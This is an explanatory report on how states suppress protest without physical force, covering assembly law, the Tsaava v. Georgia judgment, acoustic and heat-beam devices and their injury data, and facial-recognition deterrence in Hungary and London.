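# Suppressing Protest Without Force: Technologies, Harms and Accountability

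## Protest policing with and without force

Protest policing is the work that police and other state bodies do before, during and after a demonstration. Its familiar tools are physical, such as lines of officers, arrests, batons, tear gas and water cannon. But a state can also end a protest, or keep one from forming, without officers striking, holding or wounding anyone. Police can aim a painfully loud directional loudspeaker at a crowd. They can film protesters, identify them by name and let them know they have been identified. A government can order phone companies to switch off mobile data around a square, or try to calm and distract people.

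Force-free suppression means ending, shrinking or preventing a protest by methods like these. Behavioural dampening, a narrower term, means lowering people's will or ability to protest by affecting their mood, attention, expectations or means of coordination.

Most of the rules and institutions that hold police to account at protests developed around the use of batons, gas and guns. Whether they still work when nobody is physically injured is disputed, and the answer depends on how well they handle cases of injury.

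### The right of assembly and its limits

Article 21 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a UN treaty, protects the right of peaceful assembly, as do Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights and the First Amendment to the US Constitution. The UN Human Rights Committee, the group of experts that monitors the Covenant, explains the right in detail in *General comment No. 37 (2020) on the right of peaceful assembly*. The Committee's general comments carry authority as interpretations of the Covenant but, unlike the Covenant, do not bind states.

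The Committee reads the right broadly, to cover marches, sit-ins, vigils and flash mobs, even where the organisers have broken local rules on giving notice. Shoving and blocked traffic do not amount to violence, and if a few people are violent, everyone else remains protected. The right also covers planning the gathering, travelling to it, messaging other participants and broadcasting from the scene.

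A state may limit the right, but it has to justify each limit, and the justification has four parts.

- Legality: the limit needs a basis in law, and the law must be precise enough for people to know how to behave and must not give officials sweeping discretion.
- Legitimate aim: the limit must serve national security, public safety, public order, public health or morals, or the rights of others. The list is closed.
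- Necessity: the limit must answer a pressing social need, and no milder measure would do the job.
- Proportionality: the benefit must outweigh the damage to the assembly.

A city might ban a march because it would block the road to a hospital. The law may well allow the ban, and public safety is a legitimate aim, but the ban fails the necessity test if moving the march one street over would keep the road open. The Committee adds that no restriction may aim to discourage people from taking part or to cause a chilling effect, in which people hold back from lawful protest because they fear the consequences.

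The European Convention sets out nearly the same test and also expects the public to tolerate some disruption. *Protesting Without Fear*, by the United Against Torture Consortium, cites *Bukta v. Hungary*, in which the European Court of Human Rights required disruption beyond the minor disturbance that any assembly in a public place causes. American law uses different terms. *First Amendment Activity and Crowd Management*, by the Stanford Center for Racial Justice, explains that officials may regulate the time, place and manner of a protest as long as the rules apply to all expression regardless of content.

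Dispersal, which means making a crowd leave a place rather than detaining its members, is one of the most drastic limits on an assembly. The UN Committee accepts it only in exceptional cases, when the assembly as a whole is no longer peaceful or there is clear evidence of an imminent threat of serious violence that police cannot handle by narrower means, such as arresting particular people. If a crowd is peaceful but very disruptive, police may as a rule disperse it only when the disruption is "serious and sustained". Only an authorised official may give the order. Police should then avoid force if they can and use tear gas and water cannon only as a last resort, after a spoken warning and time to leave. The Stanford Center's model policy for American police departments similarly requires one incident commander to declare a "civil disturbance" before officers can order a crowd to disperse,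 use coordinated force or make mass arrests.

The four-part test does not mention force, and the Committee explicitly applies it to methods that don't involve force. States must not block or hinder internet access in connection with a peaceful assembly, even in one small area. Facial recognition can breach people's privacy even in a public street, and states may never collect information about protesters in order to intimidate them. In principle, a government that empties a square by cutting the network must meet the same test as one that sends in officers with batons. The two cases differ later, when someone tries to hold the government to that test.

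### How police come to answer for force

Accountability for ordinary protest policing depends on a series of things: a visible officer, an act that can be dated, an injured person, a record, a complaint, a court and a remedy. Several of these were present in *Tsaava and Others v. Georgia*. On the night of 20 June 2019, police in Tbilisi used rubber bullets and other force to break up an anti-government demonstration outside the Georgian parliament. The news site DFWatch put the crowd at about 12,000 and the police at roughly 5,000. Some of the demonstrators and journalists who were there took Georgia to the European Court of Human Rights, and they won in December 2025.

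Accountability starts with being able to identify the officer. The UN Committee wants uniformed officers to display identification throughout an assembly, and plain-clothes officers to identify themselves before they search, arrest or use force on anyone. These safeguards can apply even when police use no force, but they depend on an officer being present.

The next step is an act at a particular time and place, such as an order to leave, a warning or a charge. According to the Court's press release on *Tsaava*, quoted by the Georgian broadcaster 1TV in *ECHR finds Article 3 violations in Tsaava and Others v. Georgia case*, there might have been some justification for wanting to disperse the crowd, since some protesters wanted to storm the building. But the police gave no order to disperse and no clear, audible warning about the rubber bullets. The Court was able to hold these omissions against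 the police because there was an obvious moment when they should have given the order and the warning.

Protesters' injuries are evidence that the police do not control, but this evidence exists only when someone is injured. *State violence against protesters* (McEvoy, Corney and colleagues, 2024) reports that batons cause bruises, cuts, broken bones and, after repeated blows to large muscles, sometimes kidney failure. Doctors can examine and document these injuries, and the paper calls for clinicians to learn how, partly because police forces guard technical knowledge about their weapons.

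Official records also depend on force or injury, but the threshold varies by country. Police in England and Wales filed 812,449 use-of-force reports in the year to March 2025, according to the Home Office's *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* (2025). Each report covers one officer's use of force on one person. Officers must report even handcuffing someone who cooperates, drawing a baton without using it, or putting a Taser's red aiming dot on someone's chest. The FBI's *National Use-of-Force Data Collection* (2020) has a far higher threshold, covering only deaths, serious bodily injuries and shots that officers fire at or towards a person.

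The British figures on police use of force leave out force used at "designated public order events". The Home Office's *User guide to Police use of force statistics, England and Wales* explains that officers at such events may use force over a period of time against people who are not then apprehended, and cannot report it in the same detail. Individual police forces may keep their own figures, but even a baton charge against a march could be missing from the national count.

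The UN Committee says states must investigate any reasonable suspicion of unlawful force "or other violations", so the duty also covers violations that don't involve force. The automatic triggers for an investigation are narrower. Police forces in England and Wales must refer every incident involving a death or serious injury to the Independent Office for Police Conduct, the national watchdog. Where nobody is badly hurt, an investigation is more likely to depend on a complaint, and the person complaining has to know that something happened and roughly who did it.

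The European Court of Human Rights announced its *Tsaava* judgment in *Unjustified use of force and rubber bullets in dispersal of protest* (2025). It found that Georgia had violated Article 3, the ban on inhuman or degrading treatment, for 24 of the 26 applicants, both in how police treated them and in the failure to investigate. It also found violations of freedom of expression for 14 applicants and of freedom of assembly, protected by Article 11, for 11. An Article 11 claim requires only an unjustified interference with the assembly, rather than the serious suffering needed under Article 3, so in principle someone who was not injured can bring one. Yet when the Court explained why the dispersal was unjustified, it gave most weight to the excessive force and the injuries that followed.

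The news site Sakartvelos Ambebi reported in *Victims of Gavrilov Night Have Won Case in Strasbourg Court's Grand Chamber* that Georgia has to pay two applicants 75,000 euros each and two others 85,000 euros each for financial loss, as well as various sums to all the applicants for other harm. Someone with medical bills can prove financial loss much more easily than someone who decided to stay at home.

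Protesters can see an officer and date what was done only when police are present. Medical evidence requires a wound, and records and automatic referrals require some kind of force or injury. People have the right to sue over a restricted assembly even if police used no force and nobody was injured.

This chain is not a high standard. The *Tsaava* applicants waited almost six and a half years for a final judgment, and Georgia's own investigation had failed them. *Legal Framework*, a study of 18 countries by Physicians for Human Rights and INCLO, a network of civil liberties organisations, found a significant gap between the rules on force at protests and what police do. Methods that injure no one therefore have to be compared with a system that often lets baton charges go unpunished.

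### Three families of technology

*The digital repression of social movements, protest, and activism* (2022) classifies repression by who acts, whether the action is overt or covert, and whether it works by coercion or by channelling, which means steering protest into certain forms with rules and incentives. Slightly different questions matter for accountability: whether a method touches the body, whether its targets notice it, and whether anyone can trace it to an official.

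| Family | Examples | Touches the body? | Do targets notice? | Can anyone trace it to an official? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Devices that repel the body | Acoustic devices, heat beams | Yes, through pain or discomfort at a distance | Yes, at once | Usually: the device needs a crew on the spot |
| Methods that deter by identifying people | Live facial recognition, phone location records, warning texts | No | Only if the state tells them or acts on the data later | Sometimes to an agency, seldom to a person |
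| Methods that calm, distract or cut off | Reassuring messages, floods of unrelated posts, network cuts | No | A network cut, yes, though they may take it for a fault; a nudge to mood or attention, often not | With difficulty: a private company or anonymous accounts may carry it out |

These placements are approximate and can change with how police use a technology. Facial recognition cameras, for example, are far easier to notice when police put up signs beside them than when police hide them.

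The label "force-free" fits the repelling devices worst. An acoustic device is a directional loudspeaker that can carry speech a long way or emit sound loud enough to hurt. That pain is a physical effect, even though the device doesn't strike or grip anyone and its users may not intend to wound. Several bodies that write rules for police also treat force as broader than physical contact. The Home Office counts drawing a baton as force, even if the officer never swings it. The United Against Torture Consortium describes force as a continuum that includes threats and intimidation. The Stanford Center's policy bars police from using "sound cannons" to control or disperse a crowd, and the same sentence covers dogs, water cannon and rubber bullets.

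If a drawn baton counts as force, a painful beam of sound from a loudspeaker probably should too. The same loudspeaker playing a spoken announcement at an ordinary volume is no more forceful than a megaphone, so the answer depends on how police use it. "Force-free" is safest as a description of tactics in which officers do not strike, hold or wound anyone. The term does not settle whether a court would call the act force, and it no longer applies if the sound damages someone's hearing.

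### One march, four endings

In a hypothetical case, 10,000 people march through a capital city on a Saturday to oppose a new law. The organisers gave notice, and nobody is violent. The march fills a main road for an hour, and by three o'clock the crowd is standing in a square near parliament, where it plans to stay until evening. The government wants the square empty sooner and achieves this by one of four methods.

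At half past three, a commander orders the crowd over a loudspeaker to leave. Ten minutes later, a line of officers with helmets and shields advances and uses batons to strike people who are slow to move. The rest run. Forty marchers go to hospital with broken fingers, cut scalps and heavy bruising, and hundreds of others film the charge on their phones.

A police van with a flat loudspeaker on its roof parks at the edge of a square. The crew broadcasts an order to leave and then a piercing tone. People in the path of the sound cover their ears and turn away. That side of the square clears within a few minutes, and the other side soon after. No officer comes within fifty metres of a marcher, and nobody goes to hospital.

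At half past three every phone in the square receives the same unsigned text, saying that the authorities have identified its owner as a participant in the gathering. People show it to each other and some laugh, but civil servants and foreign students start to leave, then parents with children. No one ever receives a second message, but by five only a few hundred people remain.

**Network shutdown.** Mobile service stops across the city centre during a protest. The stewards can no longer coordinate through their messaging app, and the livestreams freeze. People at the back cannot find out whether the speeches have begun, and friends who planned to come later cannot find out where the crowd is. The crowd thins out over two hours. Service returns at seven, and the phone company gives no explanation.

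## Sound and heat devices that drive people away

Some police vans carry a flat loudspeaker called a long-range acoustic device. Many people call any such device an LRAD, after the American company that developed it. In 2020 the company reported that police in more than 100 countries used its products, according to *Lethal in Disguise 2*, a survey by INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights of crowd-control weapons and the injuries they cause. The best-known heat weapon is the US military's Active Denial System. Hundreds of volunteers have felt its beam, but there is no record of anyone using it on a protest.

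### How an acoustic device makes a beam

An ordinary loudspeaker spreads sound in most directions, but an acoustic device concentrates it straight ahead. Its wide panel pushes the air in step across its whole face, so the waves arrive together in front and add up. Off to one side, the waves partly cancel because they have travelled different distances and arrive out of step.

The beam's width depends on the width of the panel and the wavelength of the sound. For a round panel of diameter D and a wavelength λ, the main beam reaches an angle θ on either side of the centre line, where sin θ = 1.22 λ/D. A tone of 3,000 hertz has a wavelength of about 11 centimetres, so a panel 90 centimetres wide keeps most of the sound within about nine degrees of the centre line. At 300 hertz the wavelength is over a metre, and the same panel hardly focuses the sound. Acoustic devices therefore work best at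 fairly high frequencies. The ear is also most sensitive to these frequencies, which carry the consonants that make speech intelligible. Some sound still leaks out sideways and backwards, which is one reason the crew should wear ear protection.

Police use the device to broadcast speech and to emit a deterrent tone. The largest models can carry an intelligible voice for 8,900 metres, according to the manufacturer, so a commander can give an order to leave that the back of the crowd will hear. The deterrent tone is a shrill sound that hurts enough to make people turn away. Operators switch between the two by changing a setting. A voice at full volume can also damage hearing.

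### Distance and dose

Sound weakens as it spreads. In open air, the level at a distance of r metres is roughly

L(r) = L(1 m) − 20 log10(r)

where L(1 m) is the level in decibels one metre from the device. Each doubling of the distance takes off 6 decibels. The specifications of the LRAD 100X, a portable model, fit the rule well. It produces 136 decibels at one metre and can overcome 88 decibels of background noise at 250 metres, and since 20 log10(250) is 48, the rule also gives 88.

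How long a person can safely listen depends on the level. The US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), a government research agency, recommends a daily limit for workers of

T = 8 hours / 2^((L − 85)/3)

The formula allows eight hours at 85 decibels and halves the time for every 3 decibels above that, because 3 decibels more means about twice the sound energy. If the van's device produces 149 decibels at one metre, which is well within the range on the market, the two formulas together give these figures:

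| Distance from the device | Sound level | Recommended daily limit |
|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 129 dB | 1 second |
| 20 m | 123 dB | 4 seconds |
| 32 m | 119 dB | 11 seconds |
| 50 m | 115 dB | 28 seconds |
| 100 m | 109 dB | just under 2 minutes |

The permitted exposure time grows with the square of the distance, so someone half as far away reaches the daily limit four times as fast. The manufacturer's guidelines set a minimum distance of 10 to 20 metres. At full power, a person at that distance would reach the limit within about four seconds.

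These numbers are rough. Crews may run a device far below its maximum or sound the tone in short bursts. The first formula holds only on open ground and not very close to the panel. A wall behind the crowd can reflect enough sound to double the energy and halve the permitted time. The NIOSH limit uses A-weighted decibels, which give low notes less weight because the ear is less sensitive to them, but manufacturers often quote unweighted levels. The difference is large only for deep tones.

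The NIOSH limit is also a recommendation. The binding US workplace rule is looser, starting at 90 decibels and halving the allowed exposure time for every additional 5 decibels. NIOSH designed its limit for people who hear the noise every working day for 40 years, so exceeding it once doesn't mean someone's hearing is damaged.

Even the published output figures are uncertain. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights give a maximum of 162 decibels at one metre in their text, but 150 to 162 decibels at five metres in their table of sound levels. By the distance rule, a device that produces 162 decibels at five metres is 14 decibels louder than one that produces 162 decibels at one metre, which shortens the permitted exposure time by a factor of about 25.

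### What acoustic devices do to people

The best-documented injuries come from New York. In the early hours of 5 December 2014, police used an LRAD 100X to disperse people protesting nonviolently after a grand jury declined to indict the officer who killed Eric Garner. Officers sounded the deterrent tone 15 to 20 times in three minutes, at times less than 10 feet (about three metres) from people. At that distance, the device's maximum output is about 126 decibels, for which the NIOSH exposure limit is about two seconds.

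Protesters and journalists who were there later sued the city, in a case now known as *Edrei v. Maguire*. According to INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, the plaintiffs reported migraines, dizziness, facial pressure, ringing in the ears and sensitivity to noise. Doctors diagnosed one with tinnitus (persistent ringing) in both ears and another with hearing loss from nerve damage. A third testified that his doctor said the sound had pushed a bone in his ear inwards and damaged a nerve.

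This is good evidence that the tone can injure people at close range, but it doesn't show how often. The people who sued were those who had been hurt, and nobody tested the hearing of everyone else in the street before or after. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights found little other medical literature, and they note that critics have called the early evaluations, which came out of military development, biased or inconclusive. Audiology Australia and the American Speech-Language-Hearing Association both issued warnings in 2020. Research on loud noise in general supports those warnings, even without studies of crowds.

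More exotic claims about sound weapons have much weaker support. Article 36 (2018), a British organisation that campaigns for scrutiny of weapons, concluded that people had probably overstated the potential of sound as a weapon, and that recent research had disproved earlier claims about its effects. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights found no documented use of weapons based on sound too high or too low to hear. These findings are one reason to be cautious about reports that a sonic weapon caused a sudden panic, such as those about the disputed incident in Belgrade in March 2025.

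Simpler devices can also cause panic. Stun grenades, which are loud enough to disorient people and upset their balance, have contributed to stampedes. A piercing tone in a packed street could plausibly do the same.

### The heat beam

The Active Denial System sends out a beam of 95-gigahertz millimetre waves, a form of radio wave. The waves pass through clothing but penetrate only about 1/64 of an inch (0.4 millimetres) into the skin, where they heat the nerve endings. Within seconds, a targeted person feels intense heat and moves away, and the sensation stops once they leave the beam.

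*A Narrative Summary and Independent Assessment of the Active Denial System* (Kenny, Ziskin and colleagues, 2008) is the fullest public account of the tests. Outside experts wrote it, but the Pentagon office that sponsored the weapon funded their review. In the laboratory, people pulled away when their skin reached slightly more than 43 to 44°C. First-degree burns begin at about 51°C and second-degree burns at about 58°C. In the field, where the beam covered more of the body, volunteers moved away at lower skin temperatures than in the laboratory.

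So there is a real safety margin, but it depends on the crew and the surroundings. Unlike sound from a loudspeaker, the beam is most intense some distance from the antenna. In April 2007 an airman at Moody Air Force Base in Georgia was standing at or near that point when the operators used the wrong power and duration settings for the range. He suffered second-degree burns to about 8 per cent of his body and spent two days in a burn centre.

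Reflections can also increase heating. When researchers bounced the beam off the ground, volunteers' peak skin temperature rose by 10.9°C, compared with 7.4°C from a direct beam. The researchers concluded that this made little difference to safety because people who heat up faster also leave faster, but that reasoning holds only if people can leave.

NSWCDD, a US Navy weapons centre at Dahlgren, Virginia, counted more than 700 volunteers and over 11,000 exposures in a 2016 briefing. Defense Industry Daily, a trade publication, reports two second-degree burns among the volunteers, while Kenny and colleagues describe the 2007 case as the only injury that needed medical treatment. The two counts may use different criteria. Kenny and colleagues also record pea-sized blisters in fewer than one in 1,000 exposures, and symptoms such as pain and sore eyes that lasted more than a day in five volunteers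 in a 2003 trial.

This injury rate is low for a weapon designed to hurt people, but it comes from volunteers who knew what was coming. For the 2003 trial, researchers excluded people who had metal implants or skin conditions or wore glasses or contact lenses, and a medical monitor supervised. Outsiders can't easily check how the beam would perform on other people, because the US government classifies its range, width, power at the target and the time it takes to work. The ACLU's *Directed Energy Devices* argues that nobody has yet tested such weapons transparently and appropriately.

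The military's early concept for the system listed crowd control as a planned use, alongside guarding perimeters and harbours. In 2006 the US Air Force secretary, Michael Wynne, said that the military should try non-lethal weapons such as microwave devices on American crowds before using them in war. The army took the system to Afghanistan in 2010 and recalled it within months without using it. *DOD Demonstrates Nonlethal, Directed-energy Prototypes*, published by the military's own media service, DVIDS, covers a 2012 Pentagon demonstration of the system against people playing protesters.

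Developers have also built a model for indoor use, potentially in prisons. Adam DeMarco, a National Guard major, told Congress in 2020 that on the day federal forces cleared protesters from Lafayette Square, near the White House, a military police officer had asked whether the Guard had a heat beam or an acoustic device, and that it had neither. As of 2023, neither soldiers nor police had used the beam in an operation, according to *Category A Goods* (Edwards, 2023), a list of equipment that Alice Jill Edwards, the UN Special Rapporteur on torture, wants states to ban. The rapporteur is an independent expert appointed by the UN Human Rights Council.

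### Why a dose that is safe for most people can injure some

A crew chooses one setting for everyone in the beam, but people at different distances receive very different doses. With the 149-decibel device, a marcher 32 metres away reaches the recommended limit in 11 seconds. A marcher four metres away receives 64 times as much sound energy and reaches the limit in under a fifth of a second.

The safety of both kinds of device also depends on people protecting themselves. Firmly covering the ears cuts the sound by 20 to 30 decibels, which raises the exposure limit at 32 metres from 11 seconds to at least 19 minutes. But a parent carrying a toddler or someone pushing a wheelchair has no free hand. People at the front of a dense crowd may be unable to leave until those behind them do. Edwards argues that because the heat beam is silent and invisible, people may not know which way to run and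 could stampede.

The effects of these devices also depend on a person's age and health. A small child depends on an adult to understand the noise and find the way out. Someone who already has tinnitus or noise damage has less hearing left to lose. A person with numb skin, as some people with diabetes have, may not feel the heat meant to make them move. The Mosquito, which British police have used to disperse groups of teenagers, is designed to target people by age. It emits a pitch so high that it hurts young people but does not affect most people over 30.

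Rare injuries become likely in a large crowd. If the heat beam blistered one person in 1,000, sweeping it once across a crowd of 10,000 would blister about ten people, even if everyone there were as healthy and as free to move as the volunteers.

### The UN guidance

The main international standard on such devices is UN Human Rights' *Guidance on less-lethal weapons in law enforcement* (2020). Less-lethal weapons are meant to repel or incapacitate people with a lower risk of death than firearms. The office released an advance version as *United Nations Human Rights Guidance on Less-Lethal Weapons in Law Enforcement* (2019). The guidance isn't a treaty, but much of it restates law that binds states.

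The guidance covers legal review, testing and procurement. It builds on UN principles from 1990, under which states should carefully evaluate new weapons to limit the danger to uninvolved people. Police may use only weapons that the state has authorised, and domestic law must set conditions for their use. Officers must take particular care with children, pregnant women, elderly people and people with disabilities. They may not use force likely to cause moderate or severe injury just to gain compliance from someone who is only passively resisting. That would rule out aiming a tone loud enough to cause such injury at people sitting in a road.

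The UN office gives acoustic devices their own entry, with separate headings for potentially lawful and potentially unlawful use, so it treats them as weapons to regulate, like batons. But it says police should not use directed-energy weapons "liable to cause serious injury". Defenders of the Active Denial System can reply that the system doesn't fit that description, because 11,000 exposures led to only two serious burns. Edwards leaves no room for this argument by putting all millimetre wave weapons designed for use against people on the list of equipment to ban, at least until the doubts about pain, indiscriminate effects and long-term health are resolved.

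UN Human Rights guidance has weaker reporting rules for cases where no one is visibly hurt. When a less-lethal weapon kills or injures someone, police should report it without delay to an independent authority. For other uses, UN Human Rights says only that states "should consider" requiring police to document each one. Hearing loss can go unnoticed for days, so a crew that clears a square with a sound device may truthfully report no injuries that evening.

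States follow the guidance unevenly. The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic (2023) found no country that explicitly and comprehensively controlled the full range of police equipment it examined, and none that made information about its controls easy to find. The Torture-Free Trade Network (2026), a coalition of more than 85 civil society groups, says companies still trade less-lethal weapons with little or no oversight. The European Union has recently tightened its controls. Yet Global Issues' *The World's Right-Handed and Left-Handed Torturers* (2025) reports that exhibitors at Milipol, a security trade fair, were still promoting inherently abusive weapons in 2025. The organisers told companies to withdraw the items and closed the stall of a state-owned company that refused.

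New York has tighter rules because of a lawsuit. In a 2021 settlement, the city's police agreed to stop using the deterrent tone and to use the loudspeakers only for speech.

### Do these devices replace batons and bullets?

The main argument for sound and heat devices is that they can replace more harmful weapons. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights reviewed medical literature from 2016 to 2021 and found 2,190 people injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles. At least 12 died and 945 were permanently disabled. Metal birdshot caused 82 per cent of the injuries, so the figures overstate the danger of ordinary rubber bullets, but a device that reliably replaced them would still prevent a lot of harm. The UN's 1990 principles likewise call on states to develop non-lethal weapons so that police rely less on means that can kill or injure.

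The case for acoustic devices is strongest when police use them to broadcast speech. In Tbilisi in 2019, police gave no clear, audible warning before firing rubber bullets. A loudspeaker that the whole crowd could hear might have let many people leave unhurt. Police in Canberra used acoustic devices in 2022 only to broadcast messages.

The argument for using the painful tone depends on what police would otherwise have done. In New York in 2014 the protesters were nonviolent, and a federal appeals court later found that blocking a street did not justify force likely to cause serious injury. If batons would also have been unjustified, police should have kept talking or waited, and the tone added pain. When police in Hong Kong first used an acoustic device, in November 2019, they had already been firing tear gas and rubber bullets for months. American police used both acoustic devices and stun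 grenades in 2020. Police in these cases added the devices to their other weapons, but it is unclear whether they would have fired more rubber bullets without them.

Comparing the heat beam with other weapons is also difficult. Edwards rejects the beam partly because police could disperse a crowd by less harmful means, such as water cannon. But in Tegucigalpa, Honduras, in 2020, a jet from a water cannon detached the retina of a 26-year-old artist, Cristian Espinoza, who needed three operations. On the injury figures alone, the beam may be safer, but its tests didn't include a frightened crowd with one narrow exit.

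To settle the question, researchers would need to compare baton strikes and rounds fired at similar protests before and after a police force buys a device, allowing for crowd size and any violence. They would also need to count the protests where police used a tone but would previously have used nothing. This requires a record of every use, including those that injure no one. The national figures for England and Wales are not enough because they are incomplete for public order events.

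## Deterring protesters by identifying them

Identifying protesters can affect them days later, at home, or keep people from coming at all, whereas an acoustic device or a heat beam works only on people who are already in the street. Identification works through a chilling effect, so it may deter people the police never meet.

### From a face to a fine

For identification to deter people, a camera has to capture a usable image of a face, software has to match it to a stored image, and an official has to put a name to it. The state then has to impose a consequence, and other people have to learn of it.

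Hungary built a system of this kind in 2025, when its government wanted to stop Pride marches. *Submission for the Thematic Report of the Special Rapporteur* (2025), by Háttér Society, the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union and the Hungarian Helsinki Committee, describes how it works. Police already film almost all assemblies, and at large ones they add fixed cameras, camera vehicles and drones. They can send a picture of an unknown marcher to a system run by the Ministry of Energy. The software turns the face into a template, a numerical description of its features, and compares it with the templates in a national register. It returns the five closest matches, and police may choose a suspect from among them, though at least four will normally be other people.

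People who take part in a banned assembly can be fined up to €500. The authorities can collect the fine like a tax after 30 days, even while an appeal is pending, and people cannot do community service instead.

London police use live facial recognition to find people they are already looking for. The software compares passers-by with a watchlist of about 17,000 people, compiled mainly from custody photographs, according to Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026). If a face closely matches one on the list, the system alerts an officer, and officers in the street decide whether to stop the person. The system doesn't identify anyone who isn't on the list.

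Zalnieriute reports in *Power and Protest* that Indian police have monitored crowds using a dataset that includes "habitual protesters". Someone who goes to enough demonstrations can therefore become a person the police look for in crowds. Zalnieriute also describes police using facial recognition to identify protesters in Hong Kong, Chile and several American cities.

Besides a fine or an arrest, the consequence can be a loss of travel privileges, as it was for some Americans who observed law enforcement. But a secret consequence deters only the person who suffers it, and only if that person can guess the reason, so the state has to let people know that it is watching if it wants to deter a crowd.

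The threat of identification can also deter protesters even when it is a bluff. A study for the UN Human Rights Council found that people change their behaviour whether surveillance is real, suggested or merely perceived, according to Computer Weekly's *Chilling effects of surveillance threaten democracy, UN finds*. The unsigned text in the hypothetical march could have thinned the crowd even if nobody had compiled a list of names.

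### What the risk of a fine is worth

A simple way to put a price on the threat is to multiply the fine by the chance of having to pay it:

expected cost = p × €500

Suppose the fine for marching is €500 and police have to recognise marchers by eye, which gives them a 1 in 1,000 chance of identifying and fining any one person. The expected cost of marching is then €0.50. If automatic matching raises the chance to 1 in 2, the expected cost rises to €250, 500 times as much, even if Parliament leaves the fine unchanged.

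These probabilities are illustrative. p is the chance that every step succeeds. If capturing the face, matching it, choosing the right name and imposing the fine each succeed 80 per cent of the time, p is 0.8⁴, or about 0.41, and the expected cost is €205. If the police decide not to fine anyone, the expected cost is zero, however good the cameras are.

Police also have limited staff to process cases. Suppose they can handle 5,000 fines of €500 after a march. In a crowd of 10,000, each person has a 1 in 2 chance of being fined, so the expected cost is €250. In a crowd of 100,000 it falls to €25, and in a crowd of 300,000 to about €8. When the Hungarian Civil Liberties Union asked how police would handle thousands of identified demonstrators at once, the authorities replied only that they "may" merge related cases.

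According to the act's preamble in Magyar Közlöny, Hungary's official gazette, a person commits the offence by taking part in an assembly even though police at the scene have expressly said it is prohibited. A photograph can show that someone was in the street but not whether they heard the announcement.

Covering one's face at any assembly in Hungary is a crime punishable by up to a year in prison, so a marcher who wears a mask to lower the chance of being identified risks a criminal record instead of a fine.

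For many people, the expected cost also understates the threat. Reclaim's *Hungary's Pride Ban*, a campaign factsheet, puts €500 at about 40 per cent of the Hungarian median salary, and someone without savings can't treat a small chance of losing that much as a small fee. At a Pride march, identification may also reveal a person's sexual orientation to an employer or a parent. Marchers also had to guess p, because Hungarian authorities refused to disclose the system's accuracy, speed or capacity.

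### How deterring one person can stop a hundred

Even the threat of serious consequences may deter only a few people. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), by the sociologist Mark Granovetter, explains why deterring a few can be enough to stop a protest from growing. In Granovetter's model, each person has a threshold, the number of others who must join before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will protest alone, while someone with a threshold of 50 waits until 50 others have joined.

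Suppose 100 people have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts. The person with threshold 1 sees one protester and joins, which is enough to bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are there. If the person with threshold 1 becomes slightly more nervous and their threshold rises to 2, the first person still goes to the square, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two protesters. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, yet the protest has shrunk from 100 people to one.

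More generally, let F(n) be the number of people whose threshold is n or lower. A crowd of n people keeps growing as long as F(n) is greater than n. With the original thresholds, F(n) = n + 1 at every step until everyone has joined. After the change, F(1) = 1, so the crowd stops growing at one person.

Identification can raise people's thresholds for protesting by making it riskier for each person and by making each person expect fewer others to turn up. People deciding at home whether to go can't see how many others are there, so their expectations about turnout may matter as much as the turnout they observe.

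The model shows that a small deterrent can have a large effect, but not how often this happens. The protest in the example is fragile because only one person holds each threshold. If two people held each threshold from 0 to 99, raising one person's threshold from 1 to 2 wouldn't shrink the protest. The two people with threshold 0 would start, four more would join them, and the crowd would still reach 200. A small change can also have the opposite effect. In the group of 100 where the protest failed, everyone would come out if one person with threshold 2 became angry enough to need only one companion.

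A government that understands this has reason to focus on the people most willing to go first. *Limited Deterrence, Strong Preemption*, an August 2026 conference paper on China, distinguishes between visible cameras, which lead people to restrain themselves, and facial recognition, which lets the authorities find organisers before a protest grows. An organiser stopped in advance may still be willing to march, so this is not strictly deterrence. But whether the organiser is deterred or stopped, people waiting for someone else to start see no protest to join.

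### Cameras on the way to a London march

On 16 May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in a protest operation for the first time. They placed cameras in Camden, north London, to find people they suspected of posing a risk to public safety at Unite the Kingdom, a march organised by the far-right activist Stephen Yaxley-Lennon, known as Tommy Robinson. The cameras were on approaches to the march, not on its route.

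This was the Metropolitan Police's first use of live facial recognition at a protest, but not quite Britain's. Reuters and *England* (2026), an article by the civil liberties group Statewatch, both call it the technology's first use at a protest, but in 2018 South Wales Police ran it outside an arms fair in Cardiff while people demonstrated there. One of the demonstrators, Ed Bridges, later took the force to court.

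The Metropolitan Police said they had intelligence that someone attending the march could threaten public safety. Police Professional's *MPS to deploy facial recognition at protests for first time* (2026) reported that the force promised to base its watchlist on intelligence and to delete within seconds the biometric data of people who did not match. The facial recognition cameras were part of an operation with about 4,000 officers, who also had to police another large demonstration and a cup final. James Harman, a deputy assistant commissioner, said the force would "facilitate the right to lawful protest" and act against people who abused it.

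The campaign group Big Brother Watch (2026) called the plan "a frightening escalation" and said it would put many people off expressing their views. It argued that police could already detain anyone who was violent, and that the cameras treated everyone as a potential suspect. The group issued its statement two days before the march, so it was a prediction about turnout rather than evidence. In April a High Court judge had rejected the group's challenge to the force's use of the technology, and the government is preparing a law on it.

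The London cameras should deter a law-abiding marcher much less than the Hungarian system, by the arithmetic above. Someone who isn't on the watchlist has almost no chance of being named if the police delete the data as promised. But marchers can't check the watchlist or confirm that the data has been deleted. Police also routinely film demonstrations, and Statewatch points out that they may run facial recognition on the footage later. The cameras should therefore mainly deter people who distrust the police, and placing them a few streets from the route does little to reassure those people.

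### Scans per arrest

Opponents of the technology often point to how many people the police scan for each arrest. Published totals give these ratios:

| Police force and period | Faces scanned | Arrests | Scans per arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| London, January to April 2026 | 1.7 million | 44 | about 38,600 |
| Essex, 2024 and 2025 | 2.2 million | 117 | about 18,800 |
| South Wales, mass gatherings, January to August 2019 | over 50,000 | 9 | about 5,600 |

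The London and Essex totals come from Statewatch, which took the Essex totals from the Guardian. The South Wales totals come from Zalnieriute, and the nine are people police identified for arrest.

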